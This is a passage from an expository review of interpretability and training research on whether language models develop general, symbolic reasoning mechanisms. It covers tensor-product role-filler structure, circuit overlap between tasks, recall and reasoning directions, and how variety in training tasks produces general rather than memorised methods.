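The ABA puzzle has two roles and the Alice text has two pairs. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the same kind of structure in longer inputs. If a network represented a sentence just by adding up its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. A formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 avoids this by combining each word, or "filler", with a role such as subject or object:

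$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ convert the total to the format of the network being studied.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They then replaced the model's representations of the input in every layer with the ones the formula produced. Accuracy dropped by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

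They could also edit single pairs. To move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in a sentence, they subtracted the vector for "clever" as a description of the subject and added the one for "clever" as a description of the object. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the right answer for the edited input 90% of the time. They could usually replace a word or number by editing only its token, but moving a word to another role also required editing the other tokens. The model apparently spreads information about structure across much of the text.

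The network might have memorized a separate vector for each combination, such as "cats as subject". To test this, the researchers fitted the formula without some of the combinations and then checked whether it could predict them. Except in arithmetic, it did clearly better than a baseline that assumes words and roles don't combine systematically.

This is strong evidence that the model systematically represents who did what to whom, but it doesn't show that the model reasons generally. In one edit, the researchers changed 3 to 8 in the representation of −2 + 3 × −4, and the answer changed from −14 to −34. The formula describes how the model keeps track of which number is where, but not how it multiplies 8 by −4, which it could well do with a bag of heuristics. The researchers also had to specify the roles by hand, and roles designed for each task fitted best, so the tasks have a common format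 but not necessarily common roles. The study didn't examine which heads build the representations.

### Whether the theory still needs symbols

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. Symbolic systems have this property by design, and the neural networks of the time did not, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that those networks were poor models of the mind.

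Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, think this argument no longer works. Language models now combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences with new structures and learn from a few examples, so these abilities no longer show that human minds work with symbols. Griffiths and colleagues would still use symbols to describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve. Grammar, for instance, specifies which sentences are correct, even if nothing in the speaker's head applies its rules one by one. They also point out that language models learned from language, mathematics and code, which are symbolic systems that people had already built.

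Yang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that if networks learn to reason abstractly by developing variables and pointers, then those who said reasoning needs symbols were right about that but wrong that symbolic mechanisms have to be innate. An essay in the magazine Noema similarly distinguishes how a system came to manipulate symbols from how it works once it does.

The two views are closer than they look, and Taylor Webb is an author of both papers. Griffiths and colleagues say that evidence about how networks implement symbolic systems could restore the case for symbols, and the three-stage mechanism is evidence of that kind. But Yang and colleagues go too far in suggesting that networks can acquire these abilities only this way, because finding a mechanism in nine models that succeed doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

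Researchers also disagree about how closely a network must match a symbolic system to count as implementing one. McCoy and colleagues favour an intermediate position, limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbolic systems but never quite reach them. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's representation of the full stop at its end. The decoder got 71% of complex sentences exactly right using representations from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% using the formula's version of the same representations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a symbolic structure in a noisy form, and that the formula removes the noise. Some of this "noise" may also be information the model uses for other purposes.

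A mechanism that works on pure roles can still be narrow, whether or not the word "symbol" applies to it. The small transformers that Li and Webb trained on ABA and ABB developed symbol abstraction heads, but neither of the other two kinds. The networks kept the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate parts of their internal space, and the rule determined whether the tokens swapped places before the network read out its answer. This method works for any tokens, but it looks tailored to a choice between two roles. Li and Webb suggest that networks may need more varied rules to develop the other heads.

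### Beyond repeated syllables

Yang and colleagues also tested two kinds of analogy, though only in Llama-3.1 70B. In the first, the model had to transform "w x y" in the same way that "i j k" becomes "i j l" and "b c d" becomes "b c e". It got 99% of these right, and 82% when the first letter moved back by one instead. In the second, it had to complete a word pair with an opposite or a synonym, given example pairs such as "rich : poor". The researchers checked only whether the model ranked the right word above one particular wrong word, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 88% on opposites and 77% on synonyms.

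Patching again found the three kinds of head, in roughly the same order. In the letter puzzles, after the retrieval heads had fetched a letter such as "y", later MLP blocks also seemed to convert it to its neighbour, "z". The heads that find the right letter could in principle serve many tasks, but the step from "y" to "z" requires knowledge of the alphabet. The mixture hypothesis predicts this division.

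However, the heads that did this work were only partly the same from task to task. Yang and colleagues gave every head a score for each task and calculated the correlation between the scores:

| Kind of head | Syllables and letters | Syllables and word pairs | Letters and word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Retrieval | 0.43 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

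If the same heads did the same job in every task, these correlations should be high. But even ABA and ABB, which are nearly the same task, had a correlation of only 0.49 for symbol abstraction heads, so noise in the scores could explain some of the shortfall. Noise is a less plausible explanation for the word-pair result. For symbolic induction heads, the scores for synonyms and opposites had a correlation of −0.63, so a head that mattered for one tended not to matter for the other.

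Llama-3.1 70B may therefore have several copies of the same three-stage plan, each suited to certain relations, much as Yudin's small network seems to have learned the same procedure twice, once for addition and once for division. None of the copies would depend on content, but the model could still fail on a relation that none of them covers.

Nobody has yet shown that these heads carry out harder reasoning, such as following a proof or applying a clause in a contract to a new buyer and seller. Those tasks involve many more roles, and usually a chain of thought. A direct test would be to switch off the heads and see whether the model gets worse at such tasks. Yang and colleagues switched them off only on the syllable puzzle.

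## Whether different tasks use the same parts of the network

Several teams have run this kind of test on simpler tasks by finding the circuit for one task, switching it off, and measuring how much worse the model does on another. If a model has general methods, tasks that need the same kind of reasoning should share parts and fail together. The results seem to conflict, mostly because the teams count different things as parts.

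### Measuring overlap and damage

Patching every part of a large model separately would take too long, so these studies estimate all the effects at once. They take two versions of a prompt with different correct answers, and give each neuron $i$ the score

$$s_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the neuron's activity in the two versions of the prompt, and the last factor is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in that activity. A neuron scores high only if its activity differs between the prompts and the difference affects the answer. Similar formulas work for attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. The highest-scoring parts make up the circuit.

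The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of parts they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 10 parts that share 6 contain 14 different parts, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The index should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 70 parts from a model with 700 would share about 7, for an overlap of about 0.05.

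Overlap doesn't show how much the shared parts matter. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also measure a specificity gap. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that a model loses on task $A$ when they remove the circuit for task $B$, the gap for task $A$ among $n$ tasks is

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, removing a grammar circuit lowers it by 10, and removing a circuit for questions about colours lowers it by 20. The gap between the first drop and the average of the other two is 45 points. If removing any one of the three lowered accuracy by 60 points, the gap would be zero. The addition circuit would still be necessary for addition, but no more so than the other two.

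### Heads and blocks compared with neurons

Li and Subramani applied these measures to five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing between "Mary" and "John", multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that scored in the top 10% for at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

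When circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. With the first method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, equivalent to two 50-part circuits sharing 36 parts.

Two results count against another explanation for a gap near zero, that the removal damaged the model so badly that every task failed. Removing random parts of the same types did less damage on most tasks. Replacing activity with its average, a gentler intervention than setting it to zero, still left small gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

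When the parts were single neurons, the gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, and only the two sets of science questions had much overlap. However, the neuron circuits describe a task poorly, because the neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 89% or 78% for heads and blocks, depending on the scoring method. A bag of heuristics would produce roughly this pattern, since a neuron that detects results between 150 and 180 is irrelevant to most subtractions.

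The two results are compatible because an MLP block is large. Each block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. If addition depends on 100 of them and science questions depend on a different 100, both tasks use the same block, and removing it harms both, even though they share no neurons. Tasks that use the same neuron can also appear to share more than they do, because superposition lets one neuron help represent several unrelated features.

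Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where all six circuits shared 17 parts. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and the other three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker that begins every text. The other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task, so they are better candidates for general-purpose parts, but nobody has yet worked out what they do with those words.

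The circuits found also depend heavily on the scoring method. When the parts were heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, less than the first method's circuits for two different tasks. This weakens any claim that two tasks share a circuit, since the circuit found for each task depends on the method. The study also included no tasks that take several written steps, where a general method might be more useful.

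### Counting connections

Two tasks can use the same parts of the network but none of the same connections between those parts. Suppose the circuits for both tasks contain parts P, Q, R and S, in that order through the layers. One circuit uses the connections P–Q, Q–R and R–S, and the other uses P–R, P–S and Q–S.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found that arithmetic and language used largely separate connections in five models with up to 8 billion weights. The arithmetic tasks included sums such as 2 * 1 + 3, and the linguistic tasks included choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Circuits from one domain overlapped little with those from the other and did poorly on the other's tasks.

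They also varied the wording and the task separately. When they wrote the sums in words ("two times one plus three"), the circuit overlapped with the one for digits more than most pairs of circuits did. When they kept the digits but asked the model only to spell out the expression, the circuit was not notably similar to the one for calculating. So the circuits seem to depend more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt. An arithmetic circuit that works for both digits and words has some of the generality an abstraction needs, though only within arithmetic.

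Kisako and colleagues made a comparison closer to abstract reasoning, using sentences and sums because both have nested structure. They asked models for the first part to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5", and for the head word of the innermost phrase in "many students study". A general method for nested structure should help with both tasks, but the circuit for each task could not do the other. This is decent evidence against a shared method in these models, but the arithmetic question may not require a method for nested structure, because finding the multiplication sign is probably enough. The circuits for calculating sums didn't fully handle the question of which part comes first either, and Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't parse sums to solve them.

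Low overlap between two kinds of task can still be misleading, because tasks of the same kind may also overlap little. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with five that use language for something else, such as remembering which box holds an apple. The median overlap in connections was 0.15 between pairs of tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and one of the others, which is little evidence of a divide between the two kinds.

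Kisako and colleagues then kept one task's circuit intact and replaced the activity in the rest of the model with activity from a prompt that had a different answer. This test showed a divide, with circuits for form doing better on other tasks about form than on the rest. They suggest that a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks. If so, counting every connection equally would hide what the tasks share.

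### Four kinds of task in larger models

The models in those studies are small. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues examined six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four groups that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of MLP neurons.

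The average overlap was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. In a model with 2 million such neurons, each task has 2,000, so two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 and two from different domains about 115. Two random sets of that size would share about 2. Even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce, although some of this overlap may arise only because important neurons lie in the same layers.

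Interfering with one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. If a single group of neurons did the reasoning about sums, falling objects and people's feelings, the drop in other domains should be much larger. Within formal reasoning, the average drop was 32.0 points, but near-duplicate tasks account for part of it. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several of those are the same problems in symbols and in words. This overlap weakens the evidence that arithmetic, logic and code share a method.

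Shared vocabulary could also group the tasks, because social tasks mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. Seven of the nine physical tasks even use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues report that GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This control is evidence against the vocabulary explanation, but it isn't conclusive because GPT-2 probably also represents the vocabulary less well.

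A more important limitation is that Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, as Li and Subramani did in their fine-grained tests. Attention heads make up most of the mechanism that handles the roles in ABA puzzles, and three heads serve all four arithmetic operations in Llama 3. A model could use the same heads to pass information along in every domain and different neurons to work out what follows from it. Both studies would then find the specialized neurons but miss the shared heads.

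### A shared part may not be a shared method

Overlap between the parts of a network used for similar tasks is informative only if it clearly exceeds the overlap between unrelated ones. Researchers have often treated overlap itself as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. For example, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for "Mary" and "John" also served a task about the colours of objects. Li and Subramani point out that addition and science questions also share many parts, though hardly anyone would suggest that a model answers both by the same method. Blocks that store facts or put tokens into a usable form are necessary for almost every task.

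The same head can also respond to different things in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about links between points A, B and C. They instructed the models to determine either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether there was a direct link from A to C. Changing the instruction while keeping the facts the same changed a head's effect on later parts of the network. In one small model, the effect of one head on another more than doubled.

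They then switched the task without changing the prompt. They averaged the early activity over prompts that asked about fact 2, subtracted the average for prompts that asked about fact 1, and added the difference to the model's early activity on a prompt that asked about fact 1. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B then answered the question about fact 2. This edit and its reverse worked on all 512 test prompts per model where the two questions had different answers. In one of Gemma's heads, the edit raised the share of the response that depended on fact 2 by 97 percentage points. But restoring that head's original output reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so the model doesn't depend on any one such head to select the fact.

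The head could be using one general method even though what it responds to changes, and in this case that may be a simpler explanation than two separate methods. "Fetch the fact the question asks about" is one operation, and it has to respond to fact 1 in one prompt and fact 2 in another. A retrieval head in an ABA puzzle likewise copies whichever token fills the role. The comparison between checking a path and checking a direct link is harder to interpret, because those tasks could differ in method as well as in which facts they need.

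Measures of overlap can also miss a shared method, because different parts of a network can carry it out. In Yudin's small network, for example, the procedures for addition and division might overlap little by any of these measures.

### Recall and reasoning

If models have a general ability to reason, it might be separable from their memory for facts. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports separate pathways for the two in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the parts linked to recall lowered accuracy by 15% on factual questions and 2% on reasoning puzzles. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered accuracy by 3% on the factual questions and 14% on the puzzles.

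This is weak evidence because there were only 30 questions of each kind, so a fall of 15 percentage points would mean only four or five fewer correct answers. The paper is also inconsistent about where the pathways are. Its text places reasoning mainly in the later layers, but it lists layers 1, 2 and 18 as the ones that consistently specialized in reasoning.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes something more like a dial. They collected questions that require working something out and questions that require remembering something, and recorded the activity $h$ in the residual stream at the end of each. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

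$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

A direction in the network's activations separated questions that need reasoning from questions that need recall, across several subjects and languages. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle.

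Adding a multiple of $r$ to the models' activity, after tuning its size on separate questions, improved accuracy by 0.8 to 15.5 points in 11 of 12 combinations of four models and three reasoning tests. Subtracting a multiple of $r$ improved accuracy on most recall tests. It also tended to reduce accuracy more on school mathematics problems with changed numbers than on the published originals, perhaps because the models had memorized some of the originals.

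A single direction that affects answers in physics, mathematics and several languages must influence something these tasks have in common. That could be a shared method of reasoning, or only a signal that activates separate methods. In the network of 1,000 solvers, for example, one signal could make every solver more active and every stored fact less so, which would improve scores on many subjects even though each solver remained narrow. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would have to trace which later parts of the network respond to the direction, and whether the same parts respond in physics as in mathematics. Hong and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, mostly on problems with short answers.

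### Steps that carry over to other problems

Evidence of sharing is stronger when activity from one task does the same job in another. Feng and Steinhardt's binding identifiers meet this standard, though they only track which items go together. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for reusable steps in longer written solutions, mainly in Microsoft's Phi-4. One of their tasks was to find the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling-salesperson problem.

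Researchers grouped a model's activity at each token into 50 clusters and labeled each cluster using the surrounding text. They then averaged the output of 35 attention heads over the tokens in each cluster to get a vector for it, which applies the function-vector method to single steps of a solution. Adding the vector for "go to the nearest city next" raised the share of routes built that way by 56% over its usual level, while adding the vector for "generate a route" raised it by only 5%. The "generate a route" vector had the larger effect on the number of routes the model wrote, raising it by 144%.

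Some steps could also be combined by addition. In Llama-3-8B, one vector was extracted for finding the last point on a path and another for picking the point with the higher reward. With both vectors added and no examples, the model judged which of two paths ended at the higher reward about as well as it normally did with several examples. The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and its reasoning-trained version.

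The evidence for transfer between problems is mixed. Vectors from AIME, a school mathematics competition, made Phi-4 write more routes in the travelling-salesperson problem and build more of them by going to the nearest city. One of these vectors was labelled "plan the final answer", and there is no obvious reason for it to produce more routes. All six vectors from the travelling-salesperson problem also increased the number of routes by about 35% or more at their most effective settings. The AIME vectors may therefore have pushed the model towards longer or more careful work in general, without carrying over any particular step.

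A simpler example of transfer is more convincing. Lippl and colleagues took vectors for "first point" and "last point" from short exercises about paths, and added them just after the model had written down a route between cities. The model then mentioned the first or last city more often, depending on which vector they had added. Picking out the first or last item is a very small piece of reasoning, but the vectors had the same effect in a task quite unlike the exercises they came from.

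## How variety in training can produce a general method

Training only improves a network's predictions, and on any single task a narrow method can predict as well as a general one. The usual explanation for why networks sometimes learn general methods is that learning a separate narrow method for each task uses more capacity as the number of tasks grows. Suppose that memorising one task takes 200 bits of a network's capacity, while a general method for all tasks of that kind takes 100,000 bits. Memorising 50 tasks then takes only 10,000 bits. At 500 tasks the two approaches take the same capacity, and at 10,000 tasks memorising takes 2 million bits, 20 times as much as the general method. If training favours solutions that use less capacity, adding more tasks should eventually lead the network to learn the general method.

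However, memorising often gives slightly better predictions on familiar tasks. A network that knows the full list of tasks may recognise the current one from one or two examples, while a general method has to work it out from scratch. If this saves $\delta$ bits per prediction, then after $N$ predictions on $D$ tasks, memorising is the better bargain when

$$N\delta > 200D - 100{,}000$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, that takes 10 million predictions for 1,000 tasks and 190 million for 10,000 tasks. The general method can therefore be favored early in training but not later. In practice, a longer list also leaves smaller gaps between tasks, which shrinks $\delta$ and delays the switch further.

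### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues looked for such a tipping point in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and a result $y = w \cdot x$ plus some noise. A small transformer had to predict each result from the examples before it. The researchers trained the transformer only on a fixed list of $M$ tasks, with fresh inputs every time, and then tested it on new tasks.

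An advantage of this set-up is that statistics supplies the best possible predictor for either kind of test. For tasks on the training list, the best predictor compares the examples with every listed task and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

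Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For tasks in general, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that calculates $w$ directly from the examples and makes no use of the list:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, and $y$ contains their results.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list-based predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more examples per task brought the transformer closer to the list-based predictor, while above it, the extra examples brought it closer to ridge regression, even though it had seen each task thousands of times and the list-based predictor would have scored better in training.

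Lack of storage probably doesn't explain this, because a list of 32,768 tasks contains about 262,000 numbers and the network had roughly 1.6 million weights. But the network would also have had to compare all those tasks with the examples in a single pass, which takes more capacity than storing them. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, while making the network deeper or wider raised it. Both effects fit the argument that the network learns a general method when memorising the tasks would take too much capacity.

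### General methods that fade

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) expressed the trade-off between complexity and accuracy as a formula and tested it on regression, classification and a game with urns. Each urn contains several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. A memorising predictor works out which of the $D$ training urns the draws probably came from. A generalising predictor counts how often each type has come up, with a small correction for types that haven't appeared yet.

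After $N$ steps of training, the formula gives the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor as

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G(D)^\beta\big)$$

$\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' behaviour. The first term is memorising's accumulated advantage, and the second is the penalty for its extra complexity. The advantage grows more and more slowly, so doubling the penalty more than doubles the time until memorising takes over. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple that time.

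With only these three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely throughout training. In regression, for example, it accounted for about 97% of the variance on average. At intermediate values of $D$, the networks first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. Networks with wider MLP blocks memorised more. However, a program's compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard the program is for a transformer to implement, and the formula would need extending for tasks with more than two competing strategies.

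Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, further training brings the network ever closer to the general method. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks in the urn game kept drifting slowly towards memorising, even with many tasks. The threshold may therefore depend partly on how long researchers train the network. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, however, a general method can last indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers.

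*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) had already described this kind of fading. Its networks could label an item either by finding a labelled example in the prompt or by remembering the label from training. They learned to use the prompt, then gradually came to rely on memory instead, while the training error kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability to use the prompt had peaked. According to *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the network still used the labels in the prompt after this shift, but relied on memory for which label belonged to which item.

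In-context learning doesn't always fade during training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes one experiment in which it persisted through millions of training steps and another in which it weakened but never disappeared. According to the paper, in-context learning fades when it ends up less accurate than memory. Memory also can't replace it if the tasks never repeat. In most of the experiments in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every prompt had its own set of classes, so the network was trained on about 400 million sets, far too many to memorise.

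One network can also use both strategies. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes training on a fixed group of common tasks plus a pool of rarer ones that share 10% of the training. If the pool is small, the network memorises the rare tasks too. If it is large, each rare task gets too little training to be memorised, so the network has to learn to infer the task from the examples. Language models probably train on a similar mixture, with some facts and phrases repeated very often and many more that rarely recur.

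### Grokking

In grokking, networks learn the methods in the opposite order. A network first gets all its training examples right while failing on new ones. After a long period with no visible progress, it fairly suddenly learns to solve the new ones. Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets.

The difference in storage can explain why the general method eventually replaces memorisation. For example, addition on the 149-hour clock in Yudin's experiment has 22,201 possible sums. Each answer takes about 7.2 bits to store, so a table of half the sums takes about 80,000 bits. A network can learn such a table one entry at a time, whereas a method that arranges the numbers on a ring is useful only once its parts work together. But both methods get every training sum right, so the table has no lasting advantage in accuracy, and any pressure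 towards simpler solutions then favours the ring. In the fading experiments, memorisation eventually became more accurate than the general method on the training data, so it could replace that method despite needing more storage.

A preference for simple solutions doesn't fully explain the order in which a grokking network learns, because the network learns the more complicated solution first. The order also depends on how quickly the network can find each solution.

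### When networks learn the rule behind ABA

Li and Webb measured how variety affects a network's internal mechanism as well as its scores. They trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB puzzles, with one complete example in each prompt. To test whether a network represented the rule separately from the tokens, they averaged its activity at the third token of the example over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Then, on a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity at that position in every layer and added the ABB average.

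The flip rate is the share of new prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. A rate near 100% means that the network has a representation of the rule that works for any tokens, and that this representation determines its answer. The flip rate rose with every kind of variety they tried:

| What they varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
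|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Distinct tokens | 0% with 50 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Rules, using 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Roles each token can fill | Near 0% if every token has one fixed role | 98% if any token can fill either role |

Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. The networks trained on 200 examples failed on new prompts, so it's unsurprising that they had no representation of the rule. The ten rules used patterns of five tokens instead of three, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules. The networks with 100 tokens and two rules are more informative because they solved new puzzles but had a flip rate of only 5%. They had found another method, which Li and Webb think relied on simple statistics about the tokens.

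A shortcut that relies on the training statistics can fail when those statistics change. In the version where each token had a fixed role, Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time, so tokens that had always filled role A now filled role B. Networks trained with 100 tokens failed this test, but networks trained with a much larger vocabulary passed it, even though they could have learned the same shortcut. This may be because the shortcut requires storing about one bit per token to record its role, which comes to 100 bits for 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for 10,000 tokens. The information needed to check whether two tokens match should grow much more slowly.

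With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after the networks had learned to solve the puzzles. Li and Webb compare this to grokking, although here the first method already worked on new prompts. They used no weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so something else in the training must have favoured the change of method.

Network size also affected the flip rate. With 50 tokens, a network with about 0.5 million weights had a flip rate of 96% by the time it could solve the task. One with 86 million weights learned the task sooner but had a flip rate of 0% at that point, and its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Extra capacity seems to make it easier for a network to rely on narrow methods, as it did in the regression experiments. Large language models also train on far more varied data, so this result doesn't mean that they should be worse at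 learning general methods.

Li and Webb also tested whether the mechanism depends on the transformer design. They removed several features that seem suited to handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the puzzles instead of 20,000. A network therefore doesn't need attention to represent a rule independently of the tokens. But the plain network has no separate activity for each token, so Li and Webb had to edit its whole internal state, and nobody yet knows how it carries out the rule.

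A similar pattern appeared when networks had to remember which attribute belonged to which entity. The flip rate for the binding labels was 100% when tokens could be either entities or attributes, and 44% when each token could be only one of the two.

This is good evidence that variety can cause a network to develop a content-free representation. It is weaker evidence about how language models developed theirs, because even the transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages in the mechanism found in large models.

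### Tasks outside the training range

In their regression experiments, Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same range as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained a network on only part of the range. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, or equivalently a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks came from the whole sphere.

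When the training cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the network did well only on tasks inside it. With larger caps, it did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. An ideal predictor that knew the training range would never guess a task outside it, so the network generalised because it had not fitted that range perfectly.

In ten dimensions, a cap that reaches 120° from the pole covers about 94% of the sphere, and every missing task is the exact reverse of a task inside the cap, so generalizing to the rest of the sphere is a smaller step than it may seem from the angle alone. However, the threshold was also about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere, so the result doesn't require almost complete coverage.

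Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks to compare the effects of the number and spread of tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap learned a method that worked only for new tasks inside that cap, while those trained on many tasks from a large cap learned a method that worked everywhere. With only a few examples of a task inside their cap, the specialised networks predicted better than ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method.

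*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why varied tasks can also speed up learning. In its model, the network first learns the structure the tasks share, and then learns what is distinct about each task much faster.

All of Goddard and colleagues' main experiments used linear functions, so the network could generalise to new tasks without learning a new kind of relationship. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested whether networks can also generalise to new kinds of function. They trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks, and then gave them examples from a different kind of function. Given enough examples from a quadratic function, a network trained on linear functions still fitted a linear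 function to them, and did about as well as the best linear fit would.

They also trained one network on all three kinds of function and tested it on four other kinds, including cubic and square-root functions. On each new kind, it did about as well as the best of the three networks trained on a single kind. Training on all three gave the network more methods and a good way to choose between them, but apparently no new method. This resembles the network of 1,000 solvers, except that each solver here covers a whole family of functions, and the switch between solvers works even when none fits the problem exactly.

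Llama 3 8B, which has far more varied training, also failed a test of this kind. Wang and colleagues gave it examples in which a random linear rule assigned each token one of ten labels based on the vector that represents the token. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, although it did much better when it only had to find a repeated pair in the prompt. The task is learnable, since the researchers trained a small GPT-2 to do it. But there is little reason to expect a language model to notice a rule based on the raw coordinates of a token's vector, so the failure is weak evidence about rules that people would find natural.

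### A skill that networks learned only through broad training

Variety can also help by supplying the parts of a difficult skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) extended the odd-or-even subtasks that Michaud had earlier used to test the theory of quanta. Each input contained 64 bits. In each of the four simple subtasks, the network had to decide whether four particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In the composite task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those bits together.

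None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. When training also included the four simple subtasks in equal proportion, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within the same limit, even though it made up only a fifth of their examples. Most of those 27 needed 200 million examples or fewer.

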